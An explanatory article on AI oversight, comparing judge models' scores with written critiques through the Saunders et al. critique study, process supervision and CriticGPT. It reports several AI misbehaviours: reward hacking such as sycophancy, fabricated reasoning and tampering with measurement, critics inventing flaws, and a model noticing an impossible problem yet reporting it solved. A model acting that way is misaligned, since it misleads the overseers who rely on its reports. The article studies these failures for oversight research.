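# Does AI oversight need written critiques, or are a model's scores enough?

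## Two ways to use a model as a judge

AI developers often use one language model to judge another's work. The judge may choose which of several answers a user sees, flag outputs for a person to review, or provide the signal used to train a model. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate themselves. A judge can give a score or write a critique, and the choice affects what a person can check, how much computation the judgement takes, and what another model can learn from it.

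Take a short program. A web service keeps a list of login sessions, and a developer asks a model for a function that throws out the expired ones. The model returns this Python:

```
def drop_expired(sessions, now):
    for s in sessions:
        if s.expires < now:
            sessions.remove(s)
    return sessions
```

The function can leave expired sessions in the list, which is a security hole in a login system. The code looks correct and passes the obvious tests, such as a list with one expired session or a list in which expired and live sessions alternate. The bug occurs because the loop goes through the list by position while the fourth line deletes from that same list, and each deletion moves the later entries forward one place. When two expired sessions are next to each other, deleting the first moves the second into a position the loop has already passed, so the second stays in the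 list.

A model asked whether a function for removing expired sessions contains a flaw can return a score, such as 0.83, or write a critique, such as "The fourth line removes items from the list while the loop is still going through it, so the second of two adjacent expired sessions stays in." Both answers are correct here, but the score only gives a developer reason to suspect the function, without showing where the flaw is. With the critique, the developer can test the claim by calling the function on a list of two expired sessions and checking whether one remains.

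### How a judgement becomes a reward

Developers usually use judgements to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a reward model learns from this preference data to reproduce their choices. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small final layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. The cycle can run for thousands or millions of batches without anyone having to read the answers.

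A score is also useful without training. In best-of-N, a model writes N answers to one request, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, the developer would receive whichever of sixteen versions of the session function scored highest. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers can also use it to preview what training against a judge would encourage without having to run that training.

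Both uses share a weakness of preference data, which is that the labels record which answer a person preferred but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on these labels can reproduce undesirable tendencies in people's judgements without making clear what drives them. If the people who compared two session functions tended to prefer the one with tidier comments, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for comments.

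### Two forms of raw score

A raw score is a judgement in the form of a number with no text before it. One common way to get it is to ask a model a yes/no question and read off the probabilities that it gives to the possible next words, instead of letting it reply. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked whether an answer contained flaws and computed

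Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Suppose the model, shown the session function, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50 and "No" 0.10, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other openings such as "It" or "The". The score is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) use the same ratio but ask whether an answer is correct, so a high score means it probably is. They keep the ratio instead of the one-word verdict because the verdict loses most of the ranking. Functions scoring 0.83 and 0.55 would both be labelled "flawed", though a reviewer with time for only one should start with the first. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether a function is correct. A score of 0.83 can be read as a probability only if about 83 of every 100 programs with that score turn out to have a flaw, and someone has to check the programs to find out.

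The other form is the scalar reward, the number that a reward model produces. Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another in a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the model gives a correct version of the session function a reward of 1.9 and the buggy version 0.7. The difference is 1.2, and the formula gives a 77 per cent chance that a person would prefer the correct one. Training lowers a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If they chose the correct version, the penalty is 0.26. If the model had swapped the two rewards, it would be 1.46.

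The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves the 77 per cent unchanged. A reward of 0.7 on its own therefore gives no information about whether the function has a bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value has no intrinsic meaning as a probability. The yes/no ratio, by contrast, is meant to describe the single program being judged. Both the reward and the ratio can come from a discriminator, a model that judges whether an answer is good or flawed without having to say why.

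### Reward hacking

Every judge makes errors, and a process that selects for high scores will also select for those errors. Gaining reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking, and it requires no bad intent. Suppose that one in fifty of the policy's session functions has a bug that the judge not only misses but rates above every sound version. A single sample has the bug 2 per cent of the time. With best-of-100, the user gets a bugged function if any of the hundred has the bug, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, even though the judge is no worse at judging any given program. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result more gradually, as the policy shifts towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers track the damage by comparing the judge's scores with those of a more trusted evaluator. *Adversarial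 Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists needless length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the forms of reward hacking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also includes fabricated reasoning, so written reasoning is open to reward hacking too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats accepting a wrong answer as the judging error that matters most for training, because it rewards the policy for an invalid solution.

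### Raw score, reasoned score, checked critique

So far the judge has produced either a number or a sentence. In practice there are three arrangements, because many judges now produce both.

A raw score is a number, such as 0.83, that the model gives without writing anything first. It takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the model, but it comes with no explanation of why the judge rated one answer above another.

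A reasoned score is also a number, but the judge writes out its reasoning first. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the judge samples a text v that works through the answer. The score is then the probability of "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?", given the problem, the answer and v. The judge can repeat this several times and average the scores. The text helps produce the score, but nobody examines it. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a design in which one model writes the reasoning and a second turns it into a reward.

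A checked critique describes a specific flaw and counts only once a person or another verifier has found it valid. Saunders and colleagues used critiques to judge answers, and they counted an answer as poor if a human agreed that the critique was valid and the flaw severe. For the session function, the checker could be a test that calls the function on two adjacent expired sessions.

A reasoned score and a checked critique can contain the same paragraph of criticism, and people often mistake the first for the second. They differ in how the paragraph is used after it is written. Suppose a judge writes "The function crashes on an empty list" and returns a score of 0.83. The criticism is false, because the function returns an empty list when given one, but the score is right. If training uses only the score, it doesn't penalize the judge for the false criticism, even if the paragraph is saved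 to a log that nobody reads.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such cases by contrasting judging with mathematics. A mathematics problem usually has so many possible answers that a correct one is strong evidence of sound reasoning. A judge choosing the better of two responses can guess right half the time. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore also rewards the bad reasons that come with some of them, including complaints that are true but trivial and miss the main fault. One remedy is to grade the reasons too, as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which multiplies a reward for the verdict by a reward for the rationale so that a lucky guess alone cannot get the full reward. This checks the judge's reasons during training, but once the judge is in use, its critiques go unchecked unless someone arranges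 to check them.

The definition of a checked critique doesn't specify who checks it, and the choice matters. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to predict whether a human would find a critique valid and helpful, and they computed the prediction from the same yes/no ratio as before. If that prediction replaces the human's judgment, a raw score determines whether the critique is accepted. This may still be an improvement, since judging one specific complaint should be easier than judging a whole program, but it requires trusting the score.

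### What words can contribute

Words can help oversight in three ways, and an arrangement may have one of them without the others.

Writing a critique can give the judge more computation, because a language model can use the intermediate steps it writes in what it produces next. A judge that traces the session function through a list of two entries is more likely to notice that the function misses the second one than a judge that must answer at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, but the proposed solution counts only $10 for both. A verifier that scored the solution directly gave it 0.999. A verifier that checked it step by step found the faulty line, and its score, averaged over several such attempts, was 0.0015. This benefit would remain even if people discarded the text and kept only the score.

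Written critiques can also give a checker evidence, though this helps only if someone checks it. The benefit depends on confirming a bug in code being easier than finding one, which Saunders and colleagues take as their starting point. The developer might have stared at the session function for an hour, but needs only a minute to run the test that the critique suggests. However, a judge can offer as evidence only what it can put into words. It may have learned that code written in a certain style tends to fail, yet have no specific line to point to. This is one source of the critique-discrimination gap, or CD gap, which is the extent to which a model is better at detecting flawed answers than at stating their flaws in a way a human can confirm.

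Finally, a written critique can show how to correct the work. A score of 0.83 gives no hint of how to fix the function. Reinforcement learning can still use the score, but only crudely. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, every token of an answer gets the same credit or blame, so the function's four sound lines get the same as the faulty one. The critique identifies the fourth line as the problem and makes it fairly clear that the fix is to build a new list of live sessions and leave the old one alone. Saunders and colleagues made such correction a separate task and trained models to rewrite an answer using a critique. A false critique misdirects the repair. Someone who believed the complaint about empty lists would add a needless guard clause and leave the real bug in place.

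### Four questions for any judge

Whether a number is enough depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can a human check the judgement? To check 0.83 for the session function, a person must either find the bug or compare many such scores with known outcomes. The sentence about the fourth line takes a minute. But not every critique is so convenient. "This design will fail under heavy load" may be as hard to assess as the program itself, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some tasks offer no easier subtask for a person to evaluate.

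- What does trust in the judgement rest on? For a score, it rests on the judge's record where the truth is known, together with the assumption that the record carries over to cases where it is not. A confirmed critique needs less of this, since the bug is there whoever found it. The advantage runs one way only: when a judge finds nothing to criticise, the developer is back to relying on its record. Saunders and colleagues raise the obvious objection to their own programme, which is that if a discriminator looks excellent and generalises well, developers might as well train on it directly. Their reply, which they label speculative, is that people will be tempted to train on stand-ins wherever real outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, and will have little insight into how the resulting systems generalise.

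- Does the judgement survive optimisation? A judge that is accurate on ordinary programs may fail on programs that a policy has learned to write for it. Critiques face the same pressure from another side, because a critic that earns reward for acceptance may learn to write complaints that a checker wrongly accepts.

- Do the words add information, or only persuasion? Saunders and colleagues list among their limitations that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A developer who runs the two-session test learns whether the sentence about the fourth line is true. A developer who merely reads it learns that it sounds plausible, and so did the one about the empty list.

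## The 2022 summarisation study: models detect more flaws than they can explain

A written critique can replace a score only if the model can state most of what the score reflects. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a model that summarised short texts. The model's critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed alone, but the model was better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at saying what the flaw was. This gap strengthens the objection that developers might as well train on the score.

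### One model trained on several tasks

In topic-based summarisation, a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. OpenAI's contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries of this kind, on more than 2,000 short stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles. Saunders and colleagues then trained a single model on a set of linked tasks, including these four:

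- In the base task, the model answers the question by writing a summary.
- In the critiqueability task, it gives a yes or no to whether a summary has flaws. The probability behind that yes or no is the discriminator's score.
- In the critique task, it states a flaw in words, and it has to produce one even if the summary is perfect.
- In the helpfulness task, it gives a yes or no to whether a critique is valid and useful.

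One passage in the data is a fan story about a king called Steve. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. Someone who knows Minecraft can confirm this in seconds.

The researchers used one model for every task because, if the discriminator and the critic had been separate models, a difference between them might only have shown that one was better trained. They labelled a summary as flawed if a contractor wrote at least one critique of it, and as perfect if the contractor wrote none. The discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a contractor would find something to criticise, which is not the same as whether anything was wrong.

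### What the critiques did for human readers

In the main experiment, labellers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful it predicted they would be. They could adopt any of these with a click. The summaries came from the model, from labellers writing honestly, and from labellers who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw.

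Labellers who saw the model's critiques found fault with 78 per cent of its summaries, against 54 per cent without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took about as long either way. These results alone don't show better judgement, because a person who sees eight complaints may agree with a few bad ones. So the people who had written the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had planted and checked whether other labellers found it. Unaided labellers found it 27 per cent of the time and aided labellers 45 per cent. OpenAI reported this result in its announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The same writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 73 per cent of those from unaided labellers and 71 per cent of those from aided ones.

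Although the share of invalid critiques stayed nearly constant, their number grew. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which, together with the two percentages, implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. An editor can easily discard a false complaint, but a training process that counts every accepted complaint would penalise the model more often for work it got right.

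Even with critiques, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes a person only about ten minutes. The study also had no group of labellers who saw a score without critiques. A labeller told only that a summary was probably flawed might have looked harder and found the planted flaw too. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help labellers find flaws, but not that they help more than a score alone would.

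Critiques helped the model less than they helped people. Large models could use a critique to improve a summary, but this worked better than rewriting without one only when the researchers first picked the best of several critiques by predicted helpfulness. With roughly the same amount of compute, writing several new versions without a critique and keeping the highest-scoring one seemed to work better.

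### Putting detection and explanation on one scale

A probability and a sentence have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues got round this by giving both the same job, which is to choose the better of two answers to the same question. They compared three quantities:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the discriminator chooses between two answers by their scores.
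- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a human rates the validity and severity of both critiques, and the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw wins.

The CD gap is D minus C. The GD gap measures how much a model's answers would improve if its own discriminator selected them, and the GC gap measures how much they would improve if its critiques were used to select them.

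Take a model that gets 60 per cent of answers right. If the two answers are independent, both are right 36 per cent of the time, both are wrong 16 per cent of the time, and the remaining 48 per cent of pairs are mixed. The judge can make a difference only in the mixed pairs. If p is the share of right answers and q is how often the judge chooses correctly in a mixed pair, the accuracy after selection is

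p² + 2p(1 − p)q

A discriminator that chooses correctly in 90 per cent of mixed pairs reaches 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.90, or 79.2 per cent. If critiques lead to the correct choice in 75 per cent of mixed pairs, the result is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75, or 72 per cent. The CD gap is 7.2 percentage points. Even a perfect judge would reach only 84 per cent, because both answers are wrong in the remaining pairs.

The 75 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the model can reach it by naming a real flaw in only half of the wrong answers. This assumes that the human never accepts a false critique and that a coin toss decides whenever neither answer has a confirmed flaw.

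Comparing two answers to the same question stops a discriminator from doing well just by learning which questions are hard, as it could if accuracy were measured on separate answers. But the size of the gap also depends on how good the answers are. If 95 per cent of answers are right, only 9.5 per cent of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the same judges, with accuracies of 90 and 75 per cent on those pairs, would produce a gap of 1.4 points. A gap that shrinks as models grow may therefore mean only that their answers have improved.

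### Where the gap appeared

Besides summarisation, Saunders and colleagues used four artificial tasks in which a program has the correct answers and can stand in for the human checker. These were adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering multiple-choice questions from a reading test called RACE, and 3-SAT, in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Each task had its own form of critique. If a model answers that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. For 3-SAT, the critique must name a clause that the proposed values fail to satisfy.

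The CD gap was positive for summarisation and 3-SAT, so scores were a better guide to answer quality than critiques on those tasks. It was negative for addition, RACE and, according to an appendix, alphabetical ordering. On summarisation, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. It may have narrowed with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but it moved in the opposite direction on RACE.

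Larger models wrote more useful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But their discrimination improved too, so the gap between the two stayed about the same on summarisation. OpenAI took this to indicate that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate".

That reading may go too far for summarisation, since a discriminator can be right without having detected the flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that recognises a labeller's writing style and has learned that this labeller's summaries tend to draw criticism. The measure may also have favoured the discriminator, which was trained on the same kind of human judgements that served as ground truth for summarisation. It could therefore share the raters' blind spots without being marked wrong. Neither explanation covers 3-SAT, where a program checked the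 answers and the gap was still positive. Some of the gap therefore seems to reflect a real failure to locate what is wrong, though we can't tell from the study how much of the summarisation gap does.

Stating a flaw ought to be harder than sensing one, but some gaps are negative because a checker who knows the truth tests the critiques and not the scores. In the addition task, a model that is unsure whether a sum is right can still name the digit it finds most doubtful. If the guess is wrong, the checker rejects it, so a false complaint never counts against a correct sum. Under the coin-toss rule, a model that can name a real flaw in 90 per cent of wrong answers would choose correctly in 95 per cent of mixed pairs, which beats a discriminator that is right in 90 per cent.

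Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of keeping a human involved, but expect it to be small for very large models, which should learn to predict what the human will accept. The extra computation used to write a critique can shift the gap in the same direction. Showing the human eight critiques of a summary worked better than showing one, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from searching, but eight still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

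### If the score is better, why not train on it?

An experiment in the study's appendix strengthens the case for skipping the critiques. Saunders and colleagues took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and compared two automatic ways of picking the honest one. The first used the direct yes/no score. The second had the model write N critiques of each summary, kept the one with the highest predicted helpfulness, and treated a high prediction as a sign that the summary was flawed. This is a simple form of debate, in which one model answers and another objects. The second method improved as N grew, but it never matched the direct score and seemed to level off below it.

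No human checked the critiques in this experiment, so it is evidence against critiques that a model scores, and weaker evidence about critiques that a person confirms. The model had also learned to predict whether a critique was helpful, regardless of how serious the flaw was. For one published summary, it gave 0.73 to a critique that corrected "principals" to "principles". The labeller agreed that the critique was helpful, and the spelling was wrong, but a typo is poor evidence that a summary is misleading. A model trained to predict severity might have done better. Human checking didn't solve everything either. When people judged the critiques, the selected summaries improved as the number of candidates rose from two to four, but they may have got worse with eight. The data are noisy, but we would expect this pattern if some bad summaries had flaws that the critic couldn't state.

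Saunders and colleagues nonetheless argue, in a passage they mark as highly speculative, that developers should try to improve critiques. One reason they give is that the labels used to train the discriminator may be wrong. If labellers miss certain flaws, the discriminator will favour answers with those flaws, and selecting for high scores will produce misleading answers.

How much labelling mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. If labellers miss three flaws in ten at random, flawed summaries still get the label "flawed" 70 per cent of the time and sound ones never do, so with enough data a discriminator can still rank them correctly. If labellers never check dates, the discriminator learns that wrong dates are harmless. More data of the same kind won't correct this, but a critique that quotes the right date from the passage would. The planted flaws resemble the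 second case because their writers chose them to be easy to overlook, and critiques did help with them. The researchers concede that their labels for ordinary summaries may contain only occasional careless mistakes, which enough data can overcome.

Even where the argument works, it supports only using critiques to help people correct their labels, not training models on the critiques themselves. A developer can then train a discriminator on the corrected labels and use its score as the reward. Saunders and colleagues describe their experiment with labellers as a first step towards such a scheme.

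Their other example is a common security vulnerability that no one has discovered yet. Programmers can't label code as unsafe because of a weakness they don't know about, so their labels don't train a discriminator to penalise it. A model might still describe the weakness in a critique, because it only has to predict that a person could verify the description. If the critique includes an input that makes the program reveal another user's password, the developer can check it by running the program on that input.

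This is the best case for critiques, because the discriminator has no correct labels to learn from, which is a deeper problem than careless labelling. The case rests on two conditions. First, the critic must be able to write critiques that no labeller would have written. The model in the study was unlikely to do so because it had learned only by imitating human critiques, so the example is an argument about future critics that the experiments don't test. Second, people must be able to confirm the weakness. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) makes this condition precise by defining a critique as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a particular verifier, with a particular budget, upholds the claim on the strength of the witness. A security engineer with a free afternoon may confirm a vulnerability that a contractor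 with ten minutes would have to accept or reject without checking. Without such a witness, the critique gives the developer little more to go on than a score.

The same reasoning explains why the GC gap matters. If people can judge a task only with the help of critiques, training doesn't penalise flaws that the critic can't state. A model that can produce good answers may then drift towards worse ones that look just as good.

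### Process against outcomes

The last argument for critiques applies even if the discriminator is accurate and its labels are sound. Saunders and colleagues take it from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, who distinguish two ways of supervising a system. Outcome supervision rewards whatever works according to some measure of the result. Process supervision rewards steps that a person can understand and has reason to think are right. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go by optimising for expected reward, as an example of outcome supervision. Its example of process supervision is the James Webb Space Telescope, whose engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from but expected it to work because they understood the parts and the plan.

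Ought gives two reasons for supervising a model's process rather than its outcomes. For questions such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, the outcomes needed for training would take too long to arrive. Training on outcome measures also encourages reward hacking, which in a capable system could include tampering with the measurement itself. Closing the CD gap would help this approach, because critiques that conveyed all of the discriminator's information would let developers use an understandable process without losing performance.

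Building a system from understandable parts has considerable drawbacks, and Ought concedes most of them. A system trained end to end on a single measure will almost always do better on that measure. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced earlier structured ones. Ought is therefore arguing for worse results now in return for protection against failures that the measure doesn't capture.

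One prominent experiment suggested that supervising a model's reasoning may not mean giving up performance. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) recounts how Lightman and colleagues, in 2023, trained one reward model on labels for each step of a mathematical solution and another on final answers alone. The step-trained model led to correct solutions for 78 per cent of test problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and clearly beat the other. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says the method may prove both more effective and better aligned than supervising outcomes, but notes that nobody knew whether the result would carry over beyond mathematics. The people in the experiment only marked steps as correct or incorrect, and the reward model learned to score them, so the result favours judging steps over judging answers but has little bearing on whether the judge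 should write critiques. Outcomes in mathematics are also easy to check, so the result doesn't extend to the long-range questions that Stuhlmüller and Byun care about most.

Later work has made the contrast less sharp. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges trained only on whether final answers were correct could also become better at finding faulty steps, but this depended on the starting model. Both abilities improved together in a model based on DeepSeek-R1, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging answers and later got worse at judging steps. A developer who tracked only how well it judged answers would have missed the decline.

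Rewarding individual steps can also lead to worse outcomes. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on step rewards avoids this only if the actions that collect the most total reward also lead to the best final result. A score based only on the latest step can break this condition because it leaves out earlier evidence that should have changed the choice of action.

A solution can also fail even when every calculation in it is correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to arithmetic word problems and found that 67.1 per cent contained no false equation. In one, the solver multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, but the arithmetic was correct. An automatic detector looking for errors within the solution put the probability of failure at 0.581, too low to trigger another attempt. A written critique could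 easily state this flaw ("nothing in the problem calls for multiplying these"), but only if the critic compares the solution with the question.

It is also uncertain how much outcome supervision overlooks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. In 22 of them, the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of thought, a side remark, or a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. The sample is small and includes only questions with known answers, so it can't show what happens on questions without known answers, where Ought's case is stronger.

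### The gap since 2022

The models in the summarisation study are many generations out of date. They were also trained only on human demonstrations, without the reinforcement learning that developers already used for assistants at the time. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model can explain, though the study's method of measurement doesn't depend on which models are tested.

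Researchers have since extended the idea more than they have repeated the measurement. *ValueDCG* (2023) applied it to human values by measuring the difference between a model's ability to say which value a sentence expresses and its ability to explain why. One obstacle to repeating the measurement is the cost of having someone check the critiques. For this reason, *CriticBench* (2024) used the model's verdict to measure its critiquing ability. A benchmark built that way can't detect a CD gap because it measures only one of the two quantities.

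The closest recent figures come from models that give a verdict and an explanation together. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) first scored models on whether they correctly accepted or rejected mathematical proofs. It then also required the explanation and the location of the error to match experts' annotations. The average share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points under the stricter rule. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 55.8 per cent.

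Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, ran a similar test on seven judges that chose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. For the correct verdicts on a hard subset of 245 items, they measured how often the judge's explanation identified the actual error. The share ranged from 44.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7 per cent, but it gave a correct verdict with a supporting explanation only 76.9 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because the range of uncertainty for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11 to 78 per cent, and another language model graded the explanations and sometimes rejected good ones.

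Both studies indicate that 2025 and 2026 models still often reach a correct verdict without giving the right reason. They don't measure the CD gap as Saunders and colleagues defined it. Requiring a correct reason as well as a correct verdict can't raise a model's score, so this kind of test could never produce a negative gap like the one for addition. To find out whether checked critiques now beat scores, someone would have to use each to choose between the same pairs of answers.

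Some evidence suggests that direct training helps where scale alone didn't. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs with a second check on the flaws it claimed to find, and reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented flaws. But a model can stop inventing flaws without getting better at naming the real ones.

A model may also fail to mention a flaw it could have put into words. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gave four older models science questions with faulty premises. Without a hint, only GPT-4 noticed the fault more than 30 per cent of the time, although the models appeared able to recognise such faults when asked to judge the question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and found that a model can notice such a problem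 and still report it as solved. Better prompts and training could reduce such failures.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that other flaws may be impossible to put into words, and that the CD gap could stay large even after much effort to close it. They compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people can do at a glance without being able to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat. Their programme offers no solution for such cases, which they link to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal information it has but doesn't report.

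## Critics for code review: real flaws and invented ones

A critic can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic for computer code, CriticGPT, that caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also invented more. Companies that now use AI to review everyday code face the same problem, because they must decide which of a model's complaints to show programmers.

### Training on planted bugs

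CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and an answer containing code, then wrote comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. The summarisation critic of 2022 had learned by imitating people, but McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, so people had to judge how good each critique was. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code, they often disagreed. A complaint could be too obscure to confirm, and the worst bug might be one that neither the critic nor the contractor had noticed.

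The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. In one case, the original line created n separate empty lists, and the altered line created n references to a single list, so a change to one would change them all. Contractors also ran an existing critic on their altered code and tried to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

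The same contractor then ranked three model critiques alongside one made from their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it included a nitpick or a bug that didn't exist (a hallucinated bug). A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and the critic trained on that model's scores, so people's judgments reached the critic only through those scores.

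### Reviewers, critics and teams

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about fifty minutes per program. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already reported.

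Neither set of bugs is a neutral test, because the planted ones resembled the critic's training data and the reported ones included only bugs that people can spot. CriticGPT's special training explains only part of its lead, since ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, also beat the human reviewers on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and after that to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

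In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. These human-model teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and included fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than the model alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than the model's, and contractors deleted comments more often than they added new ones.

The critic also found problems that earlier raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and found a fault that substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of these cases. Second contractors who re-rated supposedly flawless answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. Some of this difference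 may arise because contractors saw critiques only for answers the critic had flagged. A discriminator could have flagged answers using a score alone, but the study didn't test this.

### Bugs that the score missed

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to detect whether someone had tampered with a program, hoping to measure the gap between detection and explanation. Oddly, in the 10 per cent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract the model's knowledge, and they left measuring the gap to future work.

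This is good evidence that a written critique can contain information that a score lacks, but it doesn't show that critiques would be better at separating sound programs from buggy ones. Each program was known to have a bug, and the critic only had to mention it somewhere in its comments. The count of caught bugs also didn't penalise the critic for false alarms, whereas a discriminator loses accuracy whenever it flags sound code as buggy.

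One experiment directly measured the effect of critiques on people's judgements and found no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. To find pairs that were hard enough, the researchers had sampled many solutions, so the failing ones were unusually convincing, and the critic couldn't spot their bugs either. This early critic wrote only one critique of each solution, so a stronger one might have done better. But training also involves a search for answers that look right, and the errors that matter most are the ones that remain after it.

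### Using a score to choose a critique

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. This is the usual trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs a critic catches, and precision, the share of its complaints that are right. A critic can raise its recall by flagging every line, but someone then has to read all the complaints.

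McAleese and colleagues managed the trade-off with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which uses the reward model to choose among critiques:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique if it contains no quotation, then adds the marker again. The critic must now find another passage to comment on, and it writes four continuations of each survivor.
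4. Scoring and continuing repeat until there have been four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and each later round produces 8, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, the program selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.6 and a longer one with four comments has 1.1. With a length modifier of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.8 and 1.5, and the program selects the short critique. With a modifier of 0.4, the totals are 2.4 and 2.7, and it selects the long one. The operator can choose more coverage or fewer false complaints by changing the modifier, without retraining. In the study, the four settings produced between two and five comments on average.

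The reward model's scores are used to choose a critique, which then gives the contractor specific claims to check. The reward model can compare 28 critiques for every program, which no contractor could do. But it only predicts how highly a contractor would rate a critique, without running the code or verifying any claim, so it could select a critique with a plausible invented flaw that tends to fool contractors. The search also couldn't replace training. When the researchers applied it to ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

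McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to train a separate model on the data from each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs leads to better models, but conceded that critics might add consistent biases of their own to the labels.

### A request for flaws produces flaws

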